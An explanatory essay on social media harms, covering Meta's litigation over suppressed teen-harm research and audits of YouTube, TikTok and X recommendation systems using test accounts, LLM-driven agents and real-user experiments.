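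The distinction between seeking more time and seeking more sessions matters for a claim of deception, because Zuckerberg had told Congress that more time on the feed was never a goal. It matters less to someone who can't stop checking the app. A student who opens Instagram 40 times a day for a minute each may find it harder to study than one who watches for 40 minutes after dinner, and a target of more sessions would favor the first student's habit.

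The settlement restricts both kinds of use. Meta must cap teenagers' daily time and limit their access at night, and it must stop sending them push notifications during school hours, which should reduce visits. It must also hide like counts for teenagers by default, which Instagram had chosen not to do after Project Daisy.

The deal makes smaller changes to how feeds are ranked. Teenagers will be able to opt in to a chronological feed that isn't personalized, but probably few will, because few young users turned on hidden likes when that was optional. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies too much on parental controls and doesn't confront "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

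### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

Attorney-client privilege lets companies withhold confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them. It has an exception for advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The District of Columbia, which sued Meta in October 2023, used this exception to get four documents that Meta had handed over and then demanded back.

The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes what Meta's researchers wrote to each other in them:

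- In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
- Another discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in court.
- The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

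In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but said she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. Meta called the conversations routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. This statement does not address the concern that lawyers stopped studies before they produced any findings.

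The order survived, but only after another nine months. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked D.C.'s highest court to reverse what they saw as an expansion of the exception. The court declined in July 2026 because Meta hadn't shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have the order thrown out, as Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reported. That test is hard to meet, so the ruling isn't a full endorsement of Williams's reasoning.

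Meta did better in the federal litigation in California. In January 2026, a judge ruled that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June, a magistrate judge rejected the argument again for messages in which lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck, but made Meta produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). Comparing versions can show what changed even if the lawyers' advice stays secret.

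The Oakland judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a similar approach in August. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are generally business advice and therefore not privileged. Even if a lawyer's instruction is privileged, a researcher can usually testify about what the report said before it was changed, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

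That dispute was over Jason Sattizahn, one of the former Meta employees who accused the company in 2025 of suppressing research. The states wanted him to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Gonzalez Rogers refused to block him altogether but doubted that his testimony was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the trial was about Facebook and Instagram. His account may still be good evidence of how Meta's lawyers treated research, but it provides little information about feeds. The case settled five days later.

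In September the judge ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims on 300 documents. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

### Meta's plans for its critics

On October 23, 2026, newly unredacted documents showed that Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who helped compile the catalogue of its studies. Meta was also resisting its own employees' efforts to study teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026) reported that the discussions about Haidt took place in 2023.

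*It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) also quotes a frustrated researcher in the documents, who asked whether the legal team would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". Meta also hoped to influence an assessment of social media by the National Academies of Sciences. If that failed, it planned to work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". Those evaluations could have helped show which product features cause harm.

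O'Connor studies industry influence on science and had already accused tech companies of copying the tobacco industry, so she isn't a neutral reader. The documents also show what Meta wanted to do, not necessarily what it did. One executive hoped to get "Gellman" to write a takedown, apparently meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says Meta has never contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticized Haidt's work, says the company never approached her either.

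Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, points out that Haidt's research could be weaker than he believes even if Meta tried to discredit him. Researchers who doubt his conclusions now face suspicion of working for Meta, even if they formed their views years before the meeting.

### Does exposure discourage research?

Meta's research has hurt the company badly in court and in public. If Meta had never asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel, Haugen would have had no slide about one in three teen girls to leak, and plaintiffs would have had fewer documents to quote. If companies conclude that it is safer not to study the harms of their products, exposing this research could prevent further studies.

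There is evidence that people at Meta thought this way. In an email on September 15, 2021, the day after the Journal published its article on Instagram and teenage girls, Zuckerberg raised the idea of changing the company's approach to such research. According to Law360, the analyst who told the Nashville jury that research should stay internal cited the 2021 leak as his reason. The D.C. documents are more direct evidence because the lawyers' stated concern in them was what investigators might do with the findings.

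Meta was still surveying teenagers about Instagram in 2023. Its reluctance to do such research predated Haugen's leak, since it had already dropped Project Mercury. The lawsuits and the leak probably made Meta more cautious about what its researchers asked and wrote down, but the public documents don't show how many studies it would otherwise have run.

One reply to the argument is that the states accused Meta of misleading the public, not of doing research. A company that publishes an unwelcome finding can't easily be accused of hiding it. This reply works well against deception claims but less well against negligence claims, where a study showing that a company knew about a risk helps the plaintiff whether or not the company published it. Ignorance isn't a complete defense to negligence, since a company can also be liable for risks it should have known about. But proving that a company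 should have known about a risk is harder than using its own documents to show that it did.

Facebook's history suggests that secret research can help the public, so losing it could matter more than some argue. Nobody outside the company knew about its research on emoji reactions at the time, but users still benefited when Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions in ranking posts.

The incentive would be weaker if companies had to do the research. Regulators require crash tests, so car makers can't avoid bad results by skipping them, but Meta could drop Project Mercury after the pilot without telling anyone.

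## Test accounts run by outsiders

Outsiders can open accounts on a platform, make each one behave in a fixed way, and record what the platform shows it, all without a court order or the company's help. Researchers call this a sock-puppet audit, after the slang for a fake online identity. Facebook's staff ran a similar test with the Carol Smith account, but they used only one account of each kind. Academics have since run as many as 100,000 accounts in a single study, which lets them compare whole groups of accounts.

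### How an audit works

The first step is to create accounts that the platform will treat as separate people. If two of them share a browser, one account's history can affect the other's recommendations. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, 2022) therefore ran each of their 100,000 simulated users in its own isolated browser. They couldn't open that many Google accounts, so they stayed logged out and relied on YouTube to personalize through cookies. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026) studied TikTok's phone app on simulated Android phones, and reset each phone's advertising ID so that TikTok couldn't connect a new account with an old one.

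Next, the researchers train each account by giving it a history. Each of Haroon's puppets watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds each. Training doesn't always work. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch partisan election videos, but this barely affected the politics of their feeds. They then had accounts search for well-known partisan channels by name and watch ten videos from each, on three separate days. When they checked the resulting feeds by hand, 17 of the 20 accounts were getting mostly the intended kind of politics. Without that check, they might have mistaken failed training for evidence that TikTok treats left and right alike.

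Recording what a platform shows an account can also change what it shows next. Kaplan's team needed the web address of every video, but TikTok might have counted pressing "Share" to get it as a sign of interest. The team instead read the addresses from the data passing between the app and TikTok's servers.

Finally, the researchers compare the accounts. Recommendations are partly random, so even two accounts with identical histories will get somewhat different feeds. A difference between a left-wing and a right-wing account means little unless it is larger than this random variation. Yan and Wu compared the comments TikTok showed to accounts on opposite sides with those it showed to accounts on the same side. Across 65 election videos, the accounts saw nearly the same top comments, but the order differed substantially on about a quarter of the videos.

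The meaning of a test account's result depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a viewer named Tom watches videos that average 0.6 on a scale where 0 is politically neutral and 1 is as partisan as videos get. Researchers give a bot Tom's history and then let it watch only what YouTube recommends, and its videos average 0.4. Another bot, with a neutral history, averages 0.1. Tom's bot gets more partisan videos than the neutral bot, so YouTube has responded to his tastes. But those videos are milder than the ones Tom watches, so he would watch less partisan material if he left every choice to YouTube. From the same recommendations, one research team could report that YouTube feeds people partisan videos and another that it steers them toward milder ones.

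### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer" in the New York Times. Critics feared that its recommendations gradually led viewers from mild political videos to extreme ones. Much of the early evidence came from individual stories.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was among the first large-scale tests of the idea. It covered videos from 349 channels, including ordinary media outlets and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily taking extreme positions. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate.

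Some commenters did move towards the extreme. The researchers tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on the two milder communities' videos. Of those still commenting in 2018, about 12% had by then commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 4% of people who had started with the media channels. But comments don't show whether someone found a video through a recommendation, a link from another site, or one YouTuber's interview with another.

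The team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked on five in a row at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, this viewer came across an Alt-right channel in about one attempt in 25 when following YouTube's lists of related channels. The rate fell to about one in 2,000 when the viewer followed recommended videos, which is closer to how most people use the site. Even that rate is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations to videos outside the collection, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

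The simulated viewer had no watch history, so these figures describe what YouTube recommended without personalization. Someone who had just watched 50 Alt-lite videos might have seen quite different recommendations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues admitted that they couldn't make "bold claims" about the algorithm's role. Their evidence that some viewers became more extreme is much stronger than their evidence that recommendations caused it.

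Haroon and colleagues addressed this weakness by training their puppets. They sorted the puppets into five groups, from left to right, and used the centrist puppets as the control. To score a video, they looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known conservatives (*C*) and liberals (*L*) those people followed:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{C - L}{C + L}$$

A video's slant is +1 if the people sharing it follow only conservatives and −1 if they follow only liberals. On YouTube's homepage, the median video had a slant of +0.29 for right-wing test accounts, −0.04 for centrist ones and −0.25 for left-wing ones, which shows that the recommendations reflected what each group had watched.

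Each puppet then started from one video and accepted the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. The starting videos were spread evenly across the five categories, so each category made up 20%. By the twentieth recommendation, about 27% of what right-wing puppets saw was right-wing, 1.37 times the starting share. Left-wing puppets ended with about 26% left-wing material. These increases are modest, and most of what the puppets saw at the end still came from outside their own category.

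The video a puppet was watching also seemed to matter more than what it had watched before. When right-wing puppets started from a right-wing video, the distribution of slants they saw differed from the centrist control's by as much as 23 percentage points at some point on the scale. When they started from a centrist video, the largest difference was 6 points. With 100,000 puppets, even a difference of 1.4 points was statistically significant.

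The most alarming claim was that recommendations grew "increasingly radical". Among the right-wing videos that right-wing puppets saw, the average slant rose from +0.78 to +0.83 along the trail. By the formula, the share of conservatives among the well-known partisans followed by the videos' sharers rose from 89% to about 92%. That change is small, and the score describes a video's audience rather than its content. A calm lecture that only conservatives share would score as more radical than a violent rant that people on both sides share because it horrifies them.

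The researchers later dropped the claim. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. But it did find that as the puppets followed successive recommendations, a growing share came from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-wing puppets. This is more worrying than a small shift in slant because it concerns which channels YouTube promoted, though it still comes from accounts that accepted every recommendation.

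### Bots that copy real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, replaced the centrist control with a bot that copied a real person's viewing history. They chose 125 histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a panel of almost 88,000 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

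For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same viewing record for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top "up next" video, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. Comparing the first bot with the others shows how the person's choices differed from what YouTube would have recommended based on the same history.

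The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people. The baseline gap was 0.029 for "up next" videos, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where a typical video is about 0.08 from neutral. The gap widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for every far-right video in the first 60, so 20 such videos added at least 0.04. For people who mostly watched centrist channels, all four bots got similar videos.

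The team also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots trained on far-right histories switched to a moderate person's viewing. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had nearly disappeared from the sidebar. A few still appeared on the homepage 90 videos later, and they faded more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories.

This design is better than earlier ones for testing whether YouTube pushes people beyond their own tastes, and the experiment found that it doesn't. But the real people also saw YouTube's recommendations, so some of the videos counted as their own preferences were probably ones YouTube had suggested. The experiment therefore compares letting YouTube make every choice with letting it make some of them, and doesn't show what people would have watched without recommendations. A bot that picks at random also differs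 from a viewer who picks the angriest of 30 suggestions, and the same sidebar could lead that viewer to much worse videos.

In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm, and said that this cut watch time on "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023, so their results don't show whether critics in 2018 were right about YouTube at the time. Nobody outside the company can test that any longer, because the old system is gone.

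Records of people's real browsing provide a useful check on tests with puppets. Haroon and colleagues describe a report for the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, which analyzed the browsing of 915 people. About 9% of them had seen something from an extreme channel, but when people followed a recommendation, it led to one of those channels less than 1% of the time. In an earlier study by Hosseinmardi's team of more than 300,000 people, about 40% of views of extreme videos came from the homepage or video recommendations. Some of these people moved from moderate to extreme channels, but on average they didn't watch more radical material over time or as a session went on. Those who watched radical material also tended to visit similar websites outside YouTube.

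Browsing records show what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them, which is the opposite weakness to that of puppets. Still, they fit the later audits fairly well. Recommendations supplied a large part of what a small, already interested audience watched, and there is little sign that they turned ordinary viewers into extremists. *Systematic review*, which surveyed research on YouTube's recommendations, was less reassuring and concluded that they "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". This is compatible with the other findings because such pathways can exist without many people following them.

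### TikTok's single-minded viewers

A TikTok feed can respond to how long a person lingers on a video, so a test account can train it without liking or following anything. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, each assigned its own interests. One lingered on sad videos. After about half an hour of viewing, videos about sadness and depression began to take over its feed, and they eventually made up 93% of it. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot.

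The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a smaller test for its 2022 report *Deadly by Design*. Its researchers registered TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, then paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. One account got a video about suicide within three minutes. TikTok said the researchers' behavior didn't reflect how real people use the app. The group also counted videos about these subjects without separating harmful ones from those about recovery, so its totals overstate how much of the material was dangerous.

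TikTok's objection is a good reason not to treat these figures as typical. It is less convincing as a defense of the system, because an unhappy teenager might well linger on sad videos for half an hour, and the Journal's test shows what TikTok would then recommend. Both tests lacked a good comparison. If every account likes videos about body image, the results can't show how much of that material a teenager who skipped it would have seen.

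For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues trained 32 accounts in September 2025, each on one of four subjects: climate change, vaccines, the belief that the earth is flat, or US politics. Half the accounts for each subject supported one side and half the other. Each account then used TikTok for up to an hour a day for 15 days. A language model used each video's description and a transcript of its audio to decide whether it matched the account's views. If it did, the account watched to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. The accounts did the same with any cooking video that appeared, although they had never searched for one.

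The subjects fared very differently. These are the totals for the eight accounts assigned to each one over the whole period:

| Subject | Videos on that subject |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Each political account got about 43 political videos a day, and politics made up roughly 60–80% of their feeds for most of the test. The vaccine accounts got about one vaccine video a day. Cooking videos gradually came to dominate the feeds of the vaccine, climate and flat-earth accounts. When the researchers trained another 32 accounts on both cooking and a divisive subject, cooking dominated from the start, even when the divisive subject was politics.

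TikTok may have deliberately held back subjects that attract misinformation. Pecher and colleagues point out that the most popular hashtags about vaccines and about US politics had similar numbers of uses, so a shortage of vaccine videos is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the accounts also engaged with every cooking video, so TikTok could easily get engagement from them without showing vaccine videos. A user who cared about vaccines and disliked cooking might have been shown different videos over the same two weeks. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by running matching accounts that skipped the cooking videos.

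Accounts interested in one side of US politics mostly got videos from that side, with no drift towards the other. The researchers then trained four more accounts on both sides equally and ran them for nine days in January 2026. Those accounts got far more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it, and the opposing share rose from roughly 85% to 90%. Earlier audits, from around the 2024 election, had found TikTok favoring right-wing material. Four accounts over nine days can't show that TikTok's political slant has reversed, and the researchers suspect that the news at the time affected the results.

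### Whether "Not Interested" works

Unwanted videos in a feed are less of a problem if people can easily stop them. TikTok has a "Not Interested" button, but users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it. Pressing the button is the kind of small, effortful signal that helped the listener in Shirali's model get her calm music back.

Kaplan and colleagues tested the button by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages that TikTok's app sent to the company while one account watched videos, then sent matching messages from new accounts so that TikTok registered the same viewing history for them. In a trial with cooking videos, four clones were shown about as many cooking videos as the original, and all of them were shown far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then have the clones behave differently, and any difference in their feeds would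 come from the new behavior and chance.

Accounts that had watched 25 cooking videos got 89 more among the next 200 videos in their feeds, and accounts that had watched 25 sports betting videos also got 89 more on that subject. Untrained accounts got 17 cooking videos and three about betting.

In a first test of the controls, cooking videos made up 30.5% of what clones were shown if they kept watching them, 16% if they skipped them, and 4.75% if they marked them "Not Interested", which was about the same as for an account with no history. Across 15 longer runs with cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced these videos more than skipping did in ten runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five. This evidence suggests that the button usually works for people who use it consistently, although some TikTok users complain that it does nothing.

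The effect didn't always last. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some clones began watching the subject again. The researchers counted it as a relapse if a clone then got significantly more videos on the subject than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
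| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

It is hard to say whether TikTok did anything wrong in these cases. A person who goes back to cooking videos has probably changed their mind and would be annoyed if the app didn't adjust. A gambler who has been trying to quit and watches one betting video late at night may want the app to keep following the earlier request. Both produce the same record of taps and viewing times. The same difficulty arises with the impulsive and deliberate selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Puppet accounts can't help resolve it because they have no preferences of their own.

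Outsiders have also tried to build their own controls. Haroon and colleagues designed CenterTube, a tool that plays extra videos in the background while a person isn't using YouTube. It chooses videos to make the person's homepage more politically balanced. It worked on the researchers' test accounts, though less well on right-wing ones. The tool relies on misleading YouTube about what its users watch, which suggests that they have few direct controls over their homepage.

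### Language models as users of X

Most puppets follow simple rules, such as watching every video that mentions a certain subject. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to choose each account's actions. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. OpenAI's GPT-4o played 14 characters, built from census data and the Pew Research Center's categories of American political opinion. It read the text of each post and chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

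Each account spent half its sessions on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The comparison between the two feeds acts as the control:

| Type of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Change for left-wing characters | Change for right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
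| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The changes in the last two columns are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. Overall, toxic posts rose from about 4 in every 100 to about 5. Two of the drops were too small to distinguish from chance, the one in left-leaning posts for left-wing characters and the one in toxic posts for right-wing characters. The clearest pattern is that right-leaning posts increased for both groups. Left-wing characters didn't see more left-leaning posts, which they should have if X had only been giving people more of what they agreed with.

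For You orders posts differently and also includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so the table shows the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone. The table's data also come from new accounts in an unusual month.

Using a language model also let the researchers keep a character's behavior the same while changing the information X had about it. Some copies of each character had a different age, a name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in a different place. These changes had little effect on average, but 26 of the 252 estimates for individual characters were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The effects went in different directions for different characters, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed them.

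The agents are more realistic in some ways than scripted puppets. A language model can tell a post praising a politician from one mocking him, which a keyword rule can't. But nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's imitation of a conservative retiree matches a real one, and any mistakes will affect X's data on the account and the posts it shows next. The researchers also instructed the agents to do something active at least once every five posts, which many real users never do.

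Viewing time is a particular weakness of this kind of audit. An agent stays on a post for as long as GPT-4o takes to answer, even if it then ignores the post. If a platform learns from viewing time, the audit could end up training the feed on GPT-4o's response time.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), a study of real users, suggests a different explanation for the political result. It analyzed the feeds of 806 American Twitter users from February 2023, before the site became X. It also found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, whichever party the user supported. But the advantage disappeared once the study controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. Musk's own account reached 94 of 376 users in the chronological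 feed and 179 in the algorithmic one.

So the algorithm may have rewarded agitation and closeness to its owner rather than conservative views. These are correlations from an earlier version of the system and don't prove that the same thing was happening in November 2024, but they show why finding more right-leaning posts isn't enough to identify what a ranking formula favors.

### From a puppet's feed to a person's harm

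Test accounts give researchers a degree of control they can't have over real people. Kaplan and colleagues could repeatedly give two TikTok accounts identical histories and then make one behave differently. If the two feeds then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how the system responded. Surveys of real users can't establish this, and neither can most of the documents that came out of Meta and TikTok.

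A puppet account also can't be harmed, so an audit can show that a feed is full of diet videos, but not that the videos made anyone feel worse about their body or lose sleep. Nor can it show that a feed gives people something other than what they want, because a puppet has no wants. Companies can always reply that the feed matched the account's apparent preferences, and in a sense this is true, because researchers programmed the account to show those preferences.

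The scale of the harm also depends on how many people behave like the puppet. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel, far-right channels dominated only about 1% of viewing histories. On a platform with 250 million American users, 1% would be 2.5 million people, so harm to them would still matter. But the panel's histories came only from people who watched at least 140 videos, so the true share is probably lower. Researchers could make their results easier to apply by varying how consistently their accounts watch one kind of video. If a feed fills with sad videos only when an account watches every one of them, few people are at risk. But if watching one in five is enough, TikTok's point about varied interests is much weaker.

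Platforms can also interfere with an audit, intentionally or not. X temporarily locked some of Morosini and colleagues' accounts until they confirmed an email address. Pecher and colleagues had no accounts banned, but acknowledge that TikTok may treat new accounts differently, such as by showing them a wider mix of videos while it learns their preferences. A platform that recognized a test account could show it a cleaner feed, and the researchers might never know. Efstratiou and colleagues note that YouTube has closed the data interface that made many of the early audits possible.

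To connect a test account's feed with harm, researchers need to know how many real users get a similar feed, whether those users want it, and whether they fare better when they get less of it. They could learn the first from volunteers who share their viewing records.

Earlier fieldwork in Kyrgyzstan had found that many parents and other caregivers feared YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) designed the test accounts in *Empire Amplifier* around that fear. The accounts searched and browsed as a Kyrgyz child might, and research assistants in the capital, Bishkek, identified the languages in 10,741 videos.

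YouTube mostly recommended videos in other languages. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account. The results were similar in Bishkek and in a village where people rarely speak Russian, so YouTube wasn't simply matching the local language. The researchers also found that Russian recommendations fell when a child shared a device with older relatives instead of having their own phone.

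This is stronger evidence of a problem than a count of Russian videos would be, because the families said what they wanted before the test. It still doesn't show that YouTube changes how children talk, since they also hear Russian from friends and at school. The researchers could use their discovery to test this by asking a random half of willing families to share a device, then recording a year later which language the children speak at home.

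## Experiments with real users

Several teams have recruited real users, recorded or changed what they saw, and surveyed them about it. Researchers can ask these users whether they wanted a post or felt worse after reading it, so some of this work measures the gap between engagement and user welfare more directly than any audit with artificial accounts.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 806 American Twitter users. In February 2023, they installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, then showed people both sets in random order and asked the same questions about every tweet.

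People said how angry, anxious, sad or happy the tweet's author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side and how it affected their view of the Left and the Right. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which the study used as its measure of stated preference.

The experiment compares two timelines for the same person. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both, so any extra anger in the ranked timeline comes from Twitter's software.

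| | Chronological | Engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: reader wanted more like it | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: reader didn't want them | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: reader didn't want them | 16% | 22% |
| Political tweets: author seemed angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Political tweets: reader felt worse about the other side | 34% | 38% |

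Twitter had found in its own randomized tests that people spend more time on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one. But participants in the study by Milli and colleagues wanted the ranked timeline's tweets only slightly more overall, and they wanted its political tweets less. Out of every 100 political tweets, the ranked timeline showed about six more unwanted ones than the chronological timeline did.

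The ranked timeline left readers feeling slightly more of all four emotions, including happiness. Anger rose the most, and among political tweets it was the only one that rose significantly. Labels from a language model showed a similar pattern for the same tweets, so the anger wasn't just a matter of how partisan readers saw them. The team had expected the ranked timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms tend to keep changes that bring people back.

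The unwanted tweets weren't necessarily bad for people. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and for them the ranked timeline raised the right's share of political tweets from 8% to 16%. Some of those tweets may have been unwelcome only because they came from the other side. Efstratiou and colleagues, who reused the data, found that people of the same party had more accounts in common in the chronological timeline than in the ranked one. Both findings don't fit the popular picture of the algorithm as an echo chamber. The ranked timeline also showed many people more anger.

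This may help explain why X serves more rage bait to people who call themselves Democrats, a pattern reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), which describes the reasons as unclear. If left-leaning users still see more of their opponents' posts, they have more to argue with, and X's algorithm weights replies especially heavily, according to Stanford University (2026).

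The people who react to political posts may also be unrepresentative of the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that tweets dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively. But in a survey, American adults if anything preferred the constructive tweets. A system that learns from likes would then learn the preferences of the people who click "like" most often.

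The Twitter audit surveyed people at single moments, so it doesn't show how anyone felt a week later. People also judged tweets one by one in the survey instead of scrolling past them.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, which critics of engagement ranking often ask for. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they didn't want them. Each person's simulated timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets among the about 18 different ones they had rated, with ties broken at random.

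People wanted more of these tweets only because the researchers had selected them on that basis. The selection also removed about three-quarters of the anger that Twitter's ranking had added to the chronological timeline, and readers felt happier than with either of the original timelines.

The new timeline was also more one-sided, with fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed, at 33% of political tweets compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. People mostly wanted to stop seeing attacks on their own side. Their view of their opponents wasn't significantly better after reading the new timeline than after reading Twitter's.

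The researchers solved much of this problem by subtracting half a point from the score of any hostile tweet. A hostile tweet that the user wanted then scored 0.5, less than a friendly one they wanted (1) but more than a friendly one they didn't care about (0), so the deduction only decided between tweets the user had rated equally. The share of political tweets that were hostile to the other side fell to 17%, and people wanted the resulting timeline just as much. On average, they had wanted about 11 of their 18 tweets, which left a little room to drop the hostile ones.

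Nobody has used either timeline on a live platform. A company would have to predict most of the ratings, and one platform represented at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop could do that only poorly. The pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter had picked about half of it for engagement. People might have approved of polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

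The Twitter audit recorded what people thought of each tweet without changing their feeds, but Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election did change users' feeds. Two professors led a team of outside academics and chose its 15 other members. The academics designed the studies with Meta's researchers, but the company didn't pay them and couldn't restrict their findings, according to Clegg in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*.

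Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reported that these users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram. But their political attitudes didn't detectably change, and neither did their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

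The chronological feed showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram, but less uncivil content on Facebook. If some of these changes increase polarization and others reduce it, their effects could cancel out even if ranking matters.

Two related experiments also failed to reduce polarization. One removed reshared posts from Facebook, which left people knowing less about the news. The other cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and they engaged more with the like-minded posts that remained. Clegg took the results as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't cause harmful polarization on their own. The qualification "on their own" matters because the experiments changed one feature at a time for people who had already used the platforms for years.

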